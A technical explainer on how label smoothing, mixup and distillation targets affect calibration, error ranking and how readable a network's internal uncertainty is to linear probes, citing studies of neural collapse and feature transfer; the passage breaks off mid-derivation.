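# How Soft and Interpolated Training Targets Affect the Readability of a Model's Internal Uncertainty

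## Soft targets, calibration and probes

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes, for example the kind of animal in a photograph. A language model does much the same at each step of a text, with the tokens in its vocabulary (words and word fragments) as the classes. Both output a probability for every class, and training adjusts the model to bring these probabilities close to a target. The target is usually hard, which means it gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. A soft target spreads part of the probability over other classes. It may come from label smoothing, which mixes the hard target with a uniform distribution over all classes; from mixup, which averages two training examples and their labels; from distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities; or from the votes of several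 human annotators.

Soft targets often raise accuracy and tend to improve calibration, the agreement between the confidence a model outputs and how often it is right. Networks trained on hard targets are frequently overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found that its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 16.5 percentage points.

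A model's hidden states, the vectors of activations at each layer, can contain evidence that an answer is probably wrong even when the output probability does not reflect it. Researchers look for this evidence with a probe, a small model that they train on the frozen hidden states. How soft targets affect this evidence, and how easily a probe can detect it, is a separate question from how they affect calibration.

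Similar calibration doesn't guarantee that probes will work equally well on two networks. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports calibration for the same 56-layer architecture trained on CIFAR-100 with hard targets and with smoothed ones. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.021 for the hard-target network after a one-parameter correction to its outputs, and 0.024 for the smoothed network with no correction. Suppose a probe fitted to each network scored a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time in the hard-target network but only 80% of the time in the smoothed one. Anyone relying on the smoothed network would then have probabilities that are about as trustworthy on average, but a poorer chance of catching individual mistakes. Müller and colleagues fitted no such probe and these percentages are invented, but the calibration figures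 don't rule them out.

### From the input to the stated confidence

An image enters a network as pixel values and a text as a sequence of tokens. Each layer turns the vector it receives into a new one. In a language model there is a hidden state for every token at every layer. The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer. Write its activations as $x$. The final linear layer has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and multiplying the two gives that class's logit, or raw score:

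$$z_k = x^\top w_k$$

(Appending a constant 1 to $x$ takes care of the bias term.) The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter. The gap between two classes' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a target that specifies probabilities also specifies logit gaps. Training moves the logits toward those gaps through the gradient, which for each logit under the usual cross-entropy loss is the output probability minus the target probability. This gradient passes back through $w_k$ to the hidden states, which is how changing only the labels rearranges the model's internal features.

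Some of the information in a model's hidden states never reaches its output. If a classifier has 512 activations in its penultimate layer and ten classes, nine differences between logits determine all ten probabilities, so the hidden state can vary in at least 503 independent directions without changing the output. A language model usually has far more tokens in its vocabulary than activations in its last layer, so its full set of logits generally preserves the last hidden state. Information is lost when someone reduces those tens of thousands of logits to a single number, such as the probability of the chosen token.

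### How each kind of soft target works

For a target $y$ and an output $p$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$H(y,p) = -\sum_k y_k \ln p_k$$

and it is lowest when $p$ equals $y$. With a hard target it reduces to $-\ln p$ for the correct class, which reaches zero only at an infinite logit gap. If there are ten classes and the nine wrong ones share the same logit, the loss is 0.094 at a gap of 4.5 and 0.0004 at a gap of 10, so a larger gap always pays. Guo and colleagues trace overconfidence to this: once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence.

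**Label smoothing.** Szegedy and colleagues introduced this method in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). With a small probability, the method in effect replaces the true label with a random draw from all classes. For $K$ classes and smoothing strength $\alpha$, the target becomes

$$y_k^{LS} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct class receives 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the nine others 0.01. The ideal gap between the correct logit and any other is now finite, at $\ln(0.91/0.01) = \ln 91$, or about 4.5. A larger gap raises the loss, from 0.50 at the ideal gap to 0.90 at a gap of 10. Unlike a hard target, this target also requires all nine wrong logits to be equal for every example of the class. According to Müller and colleagues, this requirement pulls the penultimate activations of a class into a tight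 cluster.

**Mixup.** Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on weighted averages of two randomly chosen examples, with inputs $x_i, x_j$ and hard labels $y_i, y_j$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda = 0.7$ and the two images show a cat and a dog, the network receives an overlay of 70% cat and 30% dog, with a target of 0.7 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0 for everything else. The ideal gap between the cat and dog logits is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, while all other logits should be as low as possible. Thulasidasan and colleagues point out in *On Mixup Training* (2019) that giving weight to more than one class stops the top logit from growing far above all the others. The weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(a,a)$ distribution, and a larger $a$ means more mixing. At $a = 1$, the setting Zhang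 and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, values of $a$ from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy and large ones led to underfitting. At $a = 0.2$, about two thirds of the draws give one image more than 90% of the weight, so most training inputs look nearly ordinary and have nearly hard targets.

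**Distillation.** A teacher's probabilities are often too close to 0 and 1 to be of much use as targets. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, illustrate this with handwritten digits: for one picture of a 2, the teacher may put the chance of a 3 at one in a million and that of a 7 at one in a billion, while for another picture of a 2 the two figures are swapped. The difference records what each picture resembles, but numbers of that size barely affect the loss. Their remedy is to divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

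$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

Teacher logits of (5, 3, 0) give probabilities of about (0.88, 0.12, 0.01) at $T = 1$ and (0.69, 0.25, 0.06) at $T = 2$. The student learns to match the softened probabilities at the same temperature and goes back to $T = 1$ after training. A common form of the loss, with $p^t$ for the teacher's output, is

$$(1-\beta)\,H(y,p) + \beta\,H\big(p^t(T),\,p(T)\big)$$

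where $\beta$ sets the balance between the true label and the teacher. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the true label. They also multiplied the teacher's term by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$.

Because teacher and student use the same temperature, a student that matches its teacher exactly ends up with the teacher's logit gaps, here 2 and 5, whatever the temperature was. Label smoothing that left 0.88 on the correct one of three classes would give 0.06 to each of the others, which corresponds to two equal gaps of about 2.7. Both targets are equally confident about the top class, but only the teacher's shows that the second class is a near miss and the third is not. The teacher's target also varies from example to example, as do targets based on annotators' votes. If seven of ten people label a face as happy and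 three as surprised, the target is 0.7 and 0.3. Smoothing softens the targets for a sharp photograph and a blurred one equally, although the model is more likely to misclassify the blurred one. So there is no reason to expect all soft targets to have the same effect on the evidence of error inside a network, even when they soften the output by the same amount.

### Calibration and error ranking

Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct, for every value of $p$. A finite sample can only approximate this. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights according to bin size:

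$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model gets 48 of 60 answers right at confidence 0.9 and 24 of 40 right at confidence 0.6, the first bin has a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy, and the second has none. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

Error ranking instead concerns whether wrong answers receive lower scores than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three right answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs,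 so the AUROC is 0.83.

Ranking is what matters in selective classification, where a model may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is the error rate on those inputs. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls. For the five answers above, risk is 0 at coverages of 20% and 40%, one third at 60%, one quarter at 80% and 40% at full coverage. Benchmarks sometimes present the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of rejected inputs. At full coverage, risk is the model's overall error rate, so the area under the risk-coverage curve reflects accuracy as well as ranking. Label smoothing often improves calibration, but *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) reports that it can make selective classification worse.

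The one-parameter correction in the CIFAR-100 pair was temperature scaling, which uses the same formula as distillation for a different purpose. After training, the developer divides all logits by a single $T$, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out validation data. Müller and colleagues used $T = 1.9$ for their hard-target network, which reduced the ECE from 0.150 to 0.021. In the 110-layer network of Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It doesn't change the hidden states or the predicted class, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change which logit is largest.

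Temperature scaling can still change how inputs rank by top probability when there are more than two classes. For example, at $T = 1$ an input with logits (2, 0, −10) has a top probability of 0.88, and one with logits (3, 0, 0) has 0.91. At $T = 2$ these become 0.73 and 0.69, which reverses the order. This happens because the second input has two other classes with non-negligible probability, while the first has only one. A study that compares the error ranking of a temperature-scaled network with that of an unscaled one should therefore compute AUROC before and after scaling.

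Good calibration and good ranking do not imply each other. The table shows two imaginary models, each right 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Model | Confidence | ECE, ten equal bins | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
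| Separating | 0.99 when right, 0.95 when wrong | 0.278 | 1 | 0.271 |

The constant model is what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls a degenerate case of calibration, because its confidence is correct on average but doesn't help tell one answer from another. The separating model is badly overconfident, but a threshold at 0.97 would catch all its mistakes. Its ECE depends on the bins. With ten bins, both confidence values fall into the top one and the ECE is 0.278, while bins fine enough to separate them give 0.292. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists this loss of detail among the measure's known biases. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, prefer bins with equal numbers of examples, since sparsely filled bins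 give noisy estimates.

The separating model is easier for a developer to repair than the constant model, because its score already ranks answers well and only needs a new mapping to a probability. A single temperature would not be enough, since it can never push the top class below an equal share of the probability. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the score, could move 0.99 close to 1 and 0.95 close to 0, reducing the Brier score to almost zero. No function of the constant model's confidence can do this, because that confidence takes only one value. Poor ranking means that the score itself lacks the information, so any improvement has to come from the other logits or the hidden states.

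Real models show milder versions of the same split. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the probability that a language model writes at the end of a forecast. The two were almost equally good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the written probability, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Probes can also be badly calibrated. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes that ranked medical statements well had an average ECE of 0.341, which fell to 0.135 after Platt scaling. A probe's calibration error is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence of error the hidden states contain. AUROC is a better measure because it stays the same when the probe's scores are rescaled, as long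 as their order doesn't change.

### What a correctness probe measures

To build a correctness probe, a researcher runs the frozen model on questions with known answers, notes whether each of the model's answers is right ($y_i = 1$) or wrong ($y_i = 0$), and stores a hidden state $h_i$ for each. The probe is usually a logistic regression. It computes a score $\sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fitting procedure chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

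$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \ln \sigma(w^\top h_i + b) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-\sigma(w^\top h_i + b)\big)\Big] + c\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

The last term penalises large probe weights, with a strength $c$ that the researcher chooses using validation data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to predict whether a sentence is grammatical, and a probe for correctness differs only in its labels. Training the probe does not change the model's weights.

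*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure for language models. Each layer has its own logistic regression probe, trained on standardised activations from the last token of a question and answer. The layer with the highest AUROC on a development set is then evaluated on the test set. The training data contain one correct and one incorrect answer for every question, with the incorrect answer drawn from the model's own generations where possible. This balances the classes, but the correct answer may not be one the model would have given. The probe therefore tests whether the hidden states distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, which is close to predicting the model's own errors but not identical.

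Probe labels can also be fractions instead of just right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model answer each question 50 times and fits a linear probe to the share of correct answers. A question that the model gets right 30 times out of 50 is labeled 0.6, whereas a single attempt would have given it a label of 0 or 1, more or less by luck.

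Probe performance also depends on which token's hidden state is used. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), probes ranked errors better from the last token of the answer, but had lower calibration error from the last token of the question.

Readability is how well a simple probe of this kind recovers the chance of error from the hidden states. It is a narrower idea than information. Every hidden state is a function of the input, so the input contains at least as much information about a coming error as any layer does, but a logistic regression on raw pixels probably wouldn't find that error. The network's layers can put the information into a form that a simple probe can use, and changing the training target can undo this without removing the information.

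A linear probe can fail completely even when the hidden state fully determines whether the answer is wrong. Suppose a hidden state has two independent activations, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the answer is wrong exactly when their signs differ. Every linear probe then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because for any weights the scores of right and wrong answers are symmetric around the same midpoint. A probe that could multiply the two activations would have an AUROC of 1.

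Evidence can be hard for a probe to read even when it lies along a single direction in the activations. Suppose training shrinks the spread along that direction to a tenth of what it was. The probe then needs weights ten times as large along it to get the same separation, which makes a squared penalty on those weights a hundred times as large. Standardising each activation corrects for individual activations that vary little, but not for a narrow direction that runs across many of them. This problem is relevant to label smoothing because it produces tight clusters. Weakening the penalty may recover part of the signal, but the probe will also fit more noise.

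A more flexible probe does not always help. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several types of probe with 600 training examples per subject area, and small neural networks had clearly higher calibration error than linear models, probably because they overfitted. A readability score therefore applies only to a particular type of probe and amount of training data. A low score may mean that the evidence is absent, encoded nonlinearly, or too faint to detect with that many examples.

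### Comparing two training targets fairly

Two networks need similar accuracy for a fair comparison of how well probes detect their errors. Suppose one network makes 20 errors per 100 images and another makes 10, and the first network's additional errors all fall on badly blurred pictures. Because blur is easy to detect, a probe will rank the first network's errors better, even though that network's hidden states may be no clearer about the errors both networks share. The networks of Müller and colleagues had closely matched accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.1% with hard targets and 72.7% with smoothing of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, with a different architecture, it was 86.8% and 86.7%. Where accuracies differ more, a researcher can pick training checkpoints that match, or look separately at the inputs that both models get wrong.

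Each model also needs its own probe, because the same hidden unit can represent different things in different training runs. Shuffling the units of a hidden layer, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but gives a probe fitted to the old order the wrong inputs. If a probe trained on the hard-target model fails on the smoothed one, the reason may be only that the two models encode the same information in different activations. Both probes should be of the same type and use the same number of training examples and range of penalties, but the penalty itself should be chosen separately for each model.

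The probe must be fitted on inputs that the model was not trained on. A large image network often classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, which leaves the probe hardly any errors to learn from. The network's hidden states also differ between training examples and new ones. In the label-smoothed network that Müller and colleagues plotted, one class formed a very tight cluster on the training set but spread out towards the other classes on the validation set. A probe fitted on the training images would have missed most of the variation that accompanies errors.

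A training target acts most directly on the penultimate layer, because only one linear map separates that layer from the loss. If smoothing removes a distinction there that earlier layers keep, probing only the penultimate layer would make it seem that the whole network had lost it. Probing every layer can show whether the distinction survives elsewhere. The best layer may differ between the models and should be chosen on validation data, because choosing it by test score would favor layers that scored well by chance.

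Finally, the comparison needs a baseline of the output score, which the model already produces and which is often strong. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested a range of uncertainty methods on ImageNet and found that the plain output of a single network was highly competitive at deciding which inputs to reject. Without this baseline, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 may seem to add information when the top probability already achieves the same score. A fair baseline also includes the gap between the two highest logits, and simple corrections to it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), one model with 1.7 billion parameters gave the right verdict on 52.5% of its problems, hardly better than chance. Correcting a constant offset in its logits raised this to 70.9%, which means some of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output.

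The baseline should be reported alongside the probe's score, not only subtracted from it. Suppose the hard-target model has an AUROC of 0.85 from its output and 0.87 from its best probe, and the smoothed model has 0.78 and 0.87. The probe's advantage grows from 0.02 to 0.09 because the output is worse, while readability is unchanged. The difference alone could be mistaken for evidence that smoothing makes internal uncertainty more readable. If the smoothed model's probe had also dropped to 0.78, the damage would extend to the hidden states, at least as measured by a linear probe. Differences of a few hundredths can also arise between training runs that differ only in their random starting weights, so each figure should be based on several runs.

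## Label smoothing and the last hidden layer

Label smoothing changes only the numbers in the target, yet it rearranges the penultimate layer enough to see the difference in a plot. The final linear map explains why. The smoothed target calls for the same gap $g$ between the correct logit and every other one, about 4.5 in the earlier ten-class example. Müller and colleagues translate the condition into distances. They treat each class's weight vector $w_k$ as a template for the class and write out its squared distance from the activations $x$:

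$$\lVert x-w_k\rVert^2 = x^\top x - 2x^\top w_k + w_k^\top w_k$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little between classes. The remaining term is minus twice the logit, so a higher logit means a shorter distance. If all the wrong logits are equal, the example is equally far from all the wrong templates. With a gap of $g$, the squared distance to each wrong template exceeds the squared distance to the correct one by $2g$, which is about 9 here. A hard target only rewards a large lead for the correct template, so a cat that looks a little like a dog can stay closer to the dog template than to the truck template with almost no increase in loss. Label smoothing penalises this difference between the wrong templates.

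This argument doesn't yet explain why examples of a class end up with nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer. Two cat examples can match the target's logit gaps exactly and still differ in the many directions that don't affect the output. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, probably reduces these differences, because it indirectly favours small activations and the shortest vector that produces the required gaps is unique.

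### Projections of the penultimate layer

To look at this geometry, Müller and colleagues chose three classes, found the plane through the classes' templates, and projected the activations of individual images onto it. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with hard targets, airplanes, automobiles and birds formed broad clusters. With label smoothing of 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The same pattern appeared with other architectures on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A difference in accuracy can't explain it, since the ImageNet network classified 80.9% of images correctly with either kind of target.

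One ImageNet plot showed two similar classes, toy poodle and miniature poodle, alongside the tench, a fish. With hard targets, the two poodle clusters lay close together, and poodle images varied in their distance from the tench cluster. With smoothing, the poodle images formed an arc, because each had to be equally far from the tench template. Müller and colleagues conclude that smoothing virtually erases information about how much a particular poodle resembles a tench.

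For a correctness probe, that may be a small loss. A network rarely mistakes a poodle for a fish, but it often confuses the two kinds of poodle, which remained hard to separate with both targets. An image's position between the two poodle templates therefore affects the chance of error much more than its resemblance to a tench. Apart from the bias terms, positions in the plane depend only on the gaps between the three logits, so the plots describe the logits as much as the hidden layer. They omit the directions that the final linear map ignores, which a probe can also use.

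Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information about individual images remains in the network's logits. They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the CIFAR-10 training set, fed randomly cropped and mirrored versions to the network, and measured the gap between the airplane and dog logits. They then estimated the mutual information between this gap and the original image, which is how much the gap reveals about which of the 600 images was used. It could range from 0 to $\ln 600$, about 6.4. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then slowly fell, especially with smoothing, until it was slightly above $\ln 2$, about 0.69. At exactly $\ln 2$, the gap would reveal only whether the image was an airplane or a dog.

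Smaller logits alone can't explain the fall, because the estimate compares the differences between images with the variation that cropping and mirroring cause in a single image. Halving every logit gap would shrink both equally and leave the estimate unchanged. Images of one class therefore became harder to tell apart relative to this variation. But the estimate covers only one logit gap, measured on training images that included hardly any errors to reveal.

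Müller and colleagues describe the spread of the CIFAR-100 cluster on validation images as "representing the full range of confidences". They find it somewhat surprising that a network can collapse its training examples and still be well calibrated.

Tighter clusters could make errors easier or harder to detect. If correctly classified images lie close to their class template, a probe can detect a misclassified image that falls between two clusters by its distance from both. But a misclassified image that falls inside the wrong cluster looks like a correct example of that class. The effect of smoothing on readability depends on how it changes the proportion of each kind of error, which the projections don't measure.

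### Neural collapse

The tight, evenly spaced clusters are an example of neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after a classifier has learned nearly all its training examples. The activations of each class shrink towards their mean. The class means move as far apart as possible, at equal angles, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with these means.

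Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, compared how far collapse goes with each target. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another small ten-class image set, for 800 passes through the data without cropping or mirroring the images. The smoothing strength was 0.05. Their measure of within-class collapse is

$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{trace}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

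where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations around their own class mean, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. A value near zero means that examples of a class hardly differ compared with the distances between classes. The smoothed networks reached lower values, and reached them sooner. Their class means were also more evenly arranged, even when the two kinds of network had the same within-class spread. The cause is the demand for equal wrong logits, which hard targets don't make.

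The theory in the same paper treats the activations as free variables and penalizes their size and the size of the final layer's weights. At the optimum, each example's activations depend only on its class, whether the targets are hard or smoothed. Stronger smoothing makes the activations and weights smaller and gives the loss a shape that should let training converge faster. Hard targets therefore preserve more of the differences between individual examples at the point where training usually stops, but they don't preserve them indefinitely. The size of the advantage will depend on how long training runs.

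Language models have too many tokens to reach the same equidistant arrangement. In a 512-dimensional space, at most 513 points can be equally far from one another, and the translation model that Müller and colleagues examined had about 30,000 tokens. Its activations still formed tight clusters with label smoothing. The model predicted only about 80% of next tokens correctly on its training set, so its clusters, unlike those in the image networks, included some examples it got wrong.

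The closest evidence on readability from Guo, Ross and colleagues comes from misclassified CIFAR-10 test images. During training, these images moved closer to the mean of the class the network wrongly predicted, and their output probabilities became more concentrated. Late in training, their average loss rose while the loss on the whole test set kept falling. An error at the wrong class mean is hard to detect with any probe on that layer. This measurement tracks collapse over time and doesn't compare the two targets, so it supports the idea that strong collapse hides errors, but not a specific estimate of how much smoothing adds to this effect.

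Both papers also measured calibration. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Study and data | Hard targets | Hard, after temperature scaling | Smoothed | Smoothed, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | – |
| Same, ImageNet | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | – |
| Same, English–German translation | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | – |
| Guo, Ross and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5.13 | 1.41 | 3.78 | 1.89 |
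| Same, CIFAR-100 | 9.89 | 5.56 | 6.73 | 6.52 |
| Same, STL-10 | 10.51 | 1.30 | 12.51 | 2.12 |

Smoothing improved calibration in five of the six comparisons without temperature scaling. But hard targets with a fitted temperature did better than smoothing in every comparison, including the three where the smoothed network was also temperature-scaled. Guo, Ross and colleagues attribute the remaining error to stronger collapse, which makes the network confident about misclassified test images. Temperature scaling can't easily correct this because it adjusts the confidence of right and wrong answers together. Their explanation is plausible, but ECE can't confirm it because it describes only the output.

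In translation, label smoothing also gave worse log loss than hard targets at every temperature tried, despite its good calibration. Log loss depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate easy tokens from difficult ones, so the smoothed output may have been less informative. Smoothing also assigns probability to thousands of implausible tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

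### Class separation and linear transfer

A probe can use the whole penultimate layer, so measurements that cover all its directions are more relevant than projections. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained the same 50-layer network on ImageNet with nine training objectives, eight times each. They defined class separation as

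$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between the activations for two images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average for any two images. Label smoothing raised $R^2$ from 0.349 to 0.420 and accuracy from 77.0% to 77.6%. In other words, two images of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as any two images with hard targets, and 58% with smoothing. That is a clear change but nowhere near total collapse. Squared-error loss, at 0.845, went much further.

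Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the penultimate activations to recognise classes from eight other datasets. Smoothing lowered accuracy on seven of them. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 54.8% on car models, from 76.9% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, and only from 62.0% to 61.6% on a set of indoor and outdoor scenes. It rose only on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, from 92.0% to 92.9%, and 25 of that dataset's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Across the objectives, greater class separation was associated with worse transfer (rank correlation −0.93).

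A further experiment supports this exception. When Kornblith and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on 40,000 ImageNet validation images to recognise the original 1,000 classes, the activations from hard-target training gave the worst results. Class separation thus helps a probe for the original classes and usually harms a probe for other distinctions. A correctness probe falls between these cases because it is applied to the kind of image the network was trained on but has to separate images that received the same predicted class. The transfer results suggest that smoothing discards some details a correctness probe could use, but they don't establish that those details predict errors.

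Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, repeated some of these measurements with a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Smoothing lowered the average within-class distance from 0.311 to 0.263 on training images and from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images, so the tightening extends to new inputs. A linear probe's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 classes fell from 81.4% to 74.6%. Kornblith and colleagues found a smaller drop on the same task, from 92.4% to 91.6%. The size of the drop evidently depends on how researchers train the network or the probe.

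*MaxSup* shows that a network can be made less confident without losing as much of the information in its features. Label smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss on the gap between the correct logit and the average logit. When the network misclassifies an image, this penalty pushes down the correct logit instead of the highest, wrong one. MaxSup always penalises the highest logit. Its within-class distance on training images was 0.293, and a CIFAR-10 probe on its features reached 81.0%, almost the same as with hard targets. Which logit is penalised seems to affect the features as well as the output. Zhou and colleagues also probed for classes, not for errors.

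### Whether smoothed teachers distil worse

Distillation also tests what a smoothed network retains, because the student learns from the teacher's output. Müller and colleagues first noticed with handwritten digits that a more accurate teacher can produce a less accurate student. A teacher trained on hard targets misclassified 0.67% of test digits, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing misclassified 0.59%, but its student misclassified 0.91%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label smoothing, because the hard-target teacher also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the smoothed teacher did not.

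Müller and colleagues ran a more careful experiment on CIFAR-10, using a 56-layer teacher and a smaller student that learned only from the teacher's output. When the teacher was trained on hard targets, the student outperformed one trained directly with label smoothing at every temperature they tried, from 1 to 16. When the teacher was trained with label smoothing, the student did no better than the directly smoothed one, and sometimes worse, even though these teachers were more accurate than the hard-target ones. Their explanation is that the smoothed teachers' outputs no longer show which other classes an individual image resembles, so the student learns little more than the label.

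Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, found the opposite on larger images. On ImageNet, a 50-layer student reached 77.1% accuracy with a smoothed teacher and 76.3% with one trained on hard targets, although the teachers' own accuracies differed by less than 0.1 points. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the students reached 82.4% and 80.9%, but the smoothed teacher was also 1.6 points more accurate than the other. Shen and colleagues agree that smoothing removes information about how very different classes resemble each other. They argue that this loss does little harm, while the centres of similar classes, such as the two poodles, move farther apart and become easier to learn.

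They also measured how much the output probabilities vary among images of the same class. Smoothing reduced this variance in every architecture they compared, but only from 0.3217 to 0.3106 in the 50-layer network and by 0.0001 in an 18-layer one. By this measure, smoothing on ImageNet removes much less information than the CIFAR-10 estimate of mutual information would suggest.

The temperature used in distillation may explain part of the disagreement. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, varied it for 50-layer teachers on ImageNet, with these student accuracies in percent:

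| Temperature | 18-layer student, hard-target teacher | 18-layer student, smoothed teacher | 50-layer student, hard-target teacher | 50-layer student, smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| 64 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that a higher temperature raises the teacher's probabilities for similar classes, which draws the student's activations towards those classes and cancels the benefit of the wider separation. They recommend a temperature of 1 for smoothed teachers. The results for the smaller student fit this account well, but the larger student still did slightly better with the smoothed teacher at temperatures of 3 and 64. Temperature also does not explain the CIFAR-10 result of Müller and colleagues, whose smoothed teachers already used a temperature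 of 1. Whether a smoothed teacher is worse seems to depend on the dataset and the student as well as the temperature.

We could infer little about probes even from a clear answer. Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged a smoothed teacher's output over 1,300 training images of standard poodles and found that it still gave more probability to the other poodle classes than to unrelated ones. This average reflects the resemblance between standard and miniature poodles, but a network could keep it intact while losing the information about which of the images it is likely to get wrong. Distillation also uses the teacher's output on training images, whereas a correctness probe needs evidence from the hidden states on new images.

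### How deep the effect goes

If smoothing affects only the last few layers, one could probe earlier layers for evidence of error. Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of networks trained with different objectives and found consistent differences only in the last third of the network. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two layers agree on which pairs of images are similar, ignoring rotations and overall rescaling of the representations. After fine-tuning, which retrains all the layers for a new task, the choice of original target made almost no difference to accuracy, which averaged 86.2% across the eight transfer datasets after hard-target training and 86.3% after smoothing.

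Both results suggest that smoothing leaves most of the network largely unchanged, but neither establishes that evidence of error survives. The alignment measure mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, so a faint signal about likely errors could disappear from an earlier layer without changing the score much. Fine-tuning can also rebuild features that the network had lost. Even if the evidence survives in an earlier layer, a linear probe may be unable to read it there.

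An account based on information theory arrives at a similar uncertainty. The information bottleneck is the idea that a good representation $T$ keeps as much information as possible about the label $Y$ while discarding the rest of the input $X$. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, takes $T$ to be a class drawn at random from the model's output probabilities. Assume that the model can fit any output and that no input appears with two different labels. At the training optimum, for any smoothing strength, the mutual information satisfies

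$$I(X;T) = I(T;Y)$$

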